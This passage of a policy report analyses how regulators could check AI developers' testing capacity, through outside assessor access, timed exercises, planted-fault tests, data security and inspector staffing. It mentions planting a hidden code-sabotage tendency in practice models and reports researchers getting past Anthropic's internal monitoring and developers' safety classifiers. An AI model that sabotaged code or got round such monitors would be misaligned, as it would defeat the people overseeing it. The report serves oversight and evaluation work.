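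Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that METR's work on its November report about the pace of Anthropic's research began well before the September pledge and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could have helped other developers go faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists which kinds of important evidence the evaluators could and couldn't discuss. A regulator could read the redacted parts in private.

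Giving outside evaluators access to unpublished information can change a conclusion. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August Risk Report along with other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

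OpenAI named four assessors in November, including Apollo, which has four months, and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, which has six weeks starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, as well as selected tests and a large number of transcripts. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the compute and must approve each person on the team. Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce says this access isn't comparable to an employee's.

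Under one of the terms, Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This term would be useful in any resource report. The EU Code doesn't require this kind of record of refused requests.

The other two arrangements are less clear. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and has preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the examination is less extensive than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. thezvi compares Goodfire's role to contract work, but also thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves credit for taking a voluntary step.

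NPR reported that some researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts it, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

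Those restrictions would badly weaken a check on shortfalls. The person who knows that a team skipped a test may be a junior engineer whom nobody approved, and internal messages may contain the only record of a request that a manager informally refused. As of late November, OpenAI's programme had produced agreements but no findings. Anthropic had started giving one evaluator the access it had promised, but that evaluator has other business with the company.

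Voluntary access can still work across several companies. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot on the risks of AI agents that developers use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave the evaluators access to its most capable internal models. A similar exercise on evaluation capacity would let one team examine several companies' records under the same definitions.

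### Timed exercises and repeated tests

A developer can employ enough evaluators and still test badly. To check how well they test, a regulator could choose one test from the developer's list and watch the team run it under a deadline.

The developer in the worked example estimated that testing a model takes 12 person-weeks per risk area. Payroll and computing records can't be used to check that estimate, but the regulator could check it by giving four evaluators three weeks to test a new model for hacking ability. If they completed only half of the planned test, that area would need about 24 person-weeks per model. With six models a year, the annual requirement would rise from 360 to 432 person-weeks and the shortfall from 96 to 168.

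The regulator could test how thorough the evaluators are as well as how fast they work. Outsiders could train ten hidden faults, such as a tendency to sabotage certain code, into a practice model, and the regulator could count how many the evaluators find. Finding seven would suggest that they catch most faults, but with such a small test their true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A result of one or two out of ten would be much more informative. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

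Companies will prepare for such exercises, just as nursing homes brought in extra staff for inspections. The regulator could make this harder by giving short notice and requiring the evaluators named in the report to do the work. It could also compare the hours those evaluators spend on the exercise with the hours they spend on ordinary tests. A special exercise of 12 person-weeks would use nearly 5% of the developer's annual testing time, so it would usually be better to observe a test that the developer had to do anyway.

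Outsiders have already tested developers' safeguards in a similar way. Charnock and colleagues' paper on internal models reports that David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found ways around classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests) at Anthropic and OpenAI. The testers found these flaws by attacking the systems directly, and a review of staffing figures would probably have missed them.

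Having outsiders repeat a completed test is cheaper than a full exercise, but the results need careful interpretation. If a model succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts when the developer tested it, an outsider making another 100 attempts could easily get anywhere from about 17 to 43 successes by chance alone. A result of 60 successes would strongly suggest that the developer had not got the best out of the model. The outsider has to test the same version, and Charnock and colleagues note that this makes stable access to a model important after the company has replaced it. OpenAI has explained that the tools and instructions around a model can also change its performance substantially, so a mismatch might come from the set-up rather than from poor testing.

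Checks can also be less reliable when evaluators have too little time for the amount of material. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often incomplete, wrong or overconfident. A regulator that uses AI to read a developer's logs should have people recheck a random sample of the AI's conclusions, using the same arithmetic as for the logs.

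### Keeping the data secure

The records inspectors examine would be valuable to competitors and attackers. The simplest protection would be for inspectors to read the raw records on the developer's premises and take away only the totals, the results of their checks and any evidence of a false entry.

Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries already use, including accounts that expire automatically, logs of which files a visitor opened, on-site reading rooms and background checks. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, or having an AI system summarise information that the company can't share directly. The AI system would need testing first, because its summaries could leave out important information.

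Inspectors also remember what they see, and one who visits several developers may accidentally reveal one company's methods to another. Waiting periods before inspectors can join a developer would reduce the risk, but they would make it harder to recruit people who might want to work for one later.

The regulator could ask for percentages or ranges in routine reports and demand exact figures only during an inspection. This would leave less information for anyone to steal from the regulator, and the developer would still have to keep full records in case inspectors came.

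### Whether regulators have the staff

A regulator could check the reports with a small staff. If inspecting one quarterly report takes 30 working days, or six person-weeks, the time might be divided as follows: 11 days for 22 record checks, five for ten interviews, ten for comparing the payroll and computing totals, and four for writing up. Inspecting four reports a year from each of five developers would then take 120 person-weeks. Observing one test a year at each developer would add 60, assuming 12 person-weeks per test. The total of 180 person-weeks would require just over four full-time inspectors, although a dispute with one company could occupy them for months.

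Finding four people with the right skills is harder. They would have to understand both company records and AI testing, and the developers they inspect would compete to hire them. Three people who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's guide to California's law, to which Ziosi contributed, have since moved: one writer to the state, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI.

The European AI Office is probably the best placed of the three regulators to check the reports. The European Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. The office can also demand information and access to models. But it has many other duties under the AI Act, so its total headcount is a poor guide to how many people could inspect a testing team, which is the same problem regulators have with developers' headcounts.

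California's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, receives the developers' summaries, but the attorney general enforces the law. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents and its managers to testify, but it is a slow and expensive way to find out whether a team had enough testers.

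New York has placed its new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department's examiners are used to reading confidential company records and challenging the people who wrote them. They could check payroll and invoices with little extra training, but the office would need specialists to judge the tests, either on staff or on contract from groups such as METR. Outside specialists would have to disclose any work they do for the developers.

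If the EU, California and New York each carried out their own inspections, they would need about 12 inspectors in total, and each developer would answer the same questions three times. A joint team of four or five could do the work and would see more companies' records than any of the three regulators would alone. The team would need legal authority to share its findings, which current state laws only partly provide.
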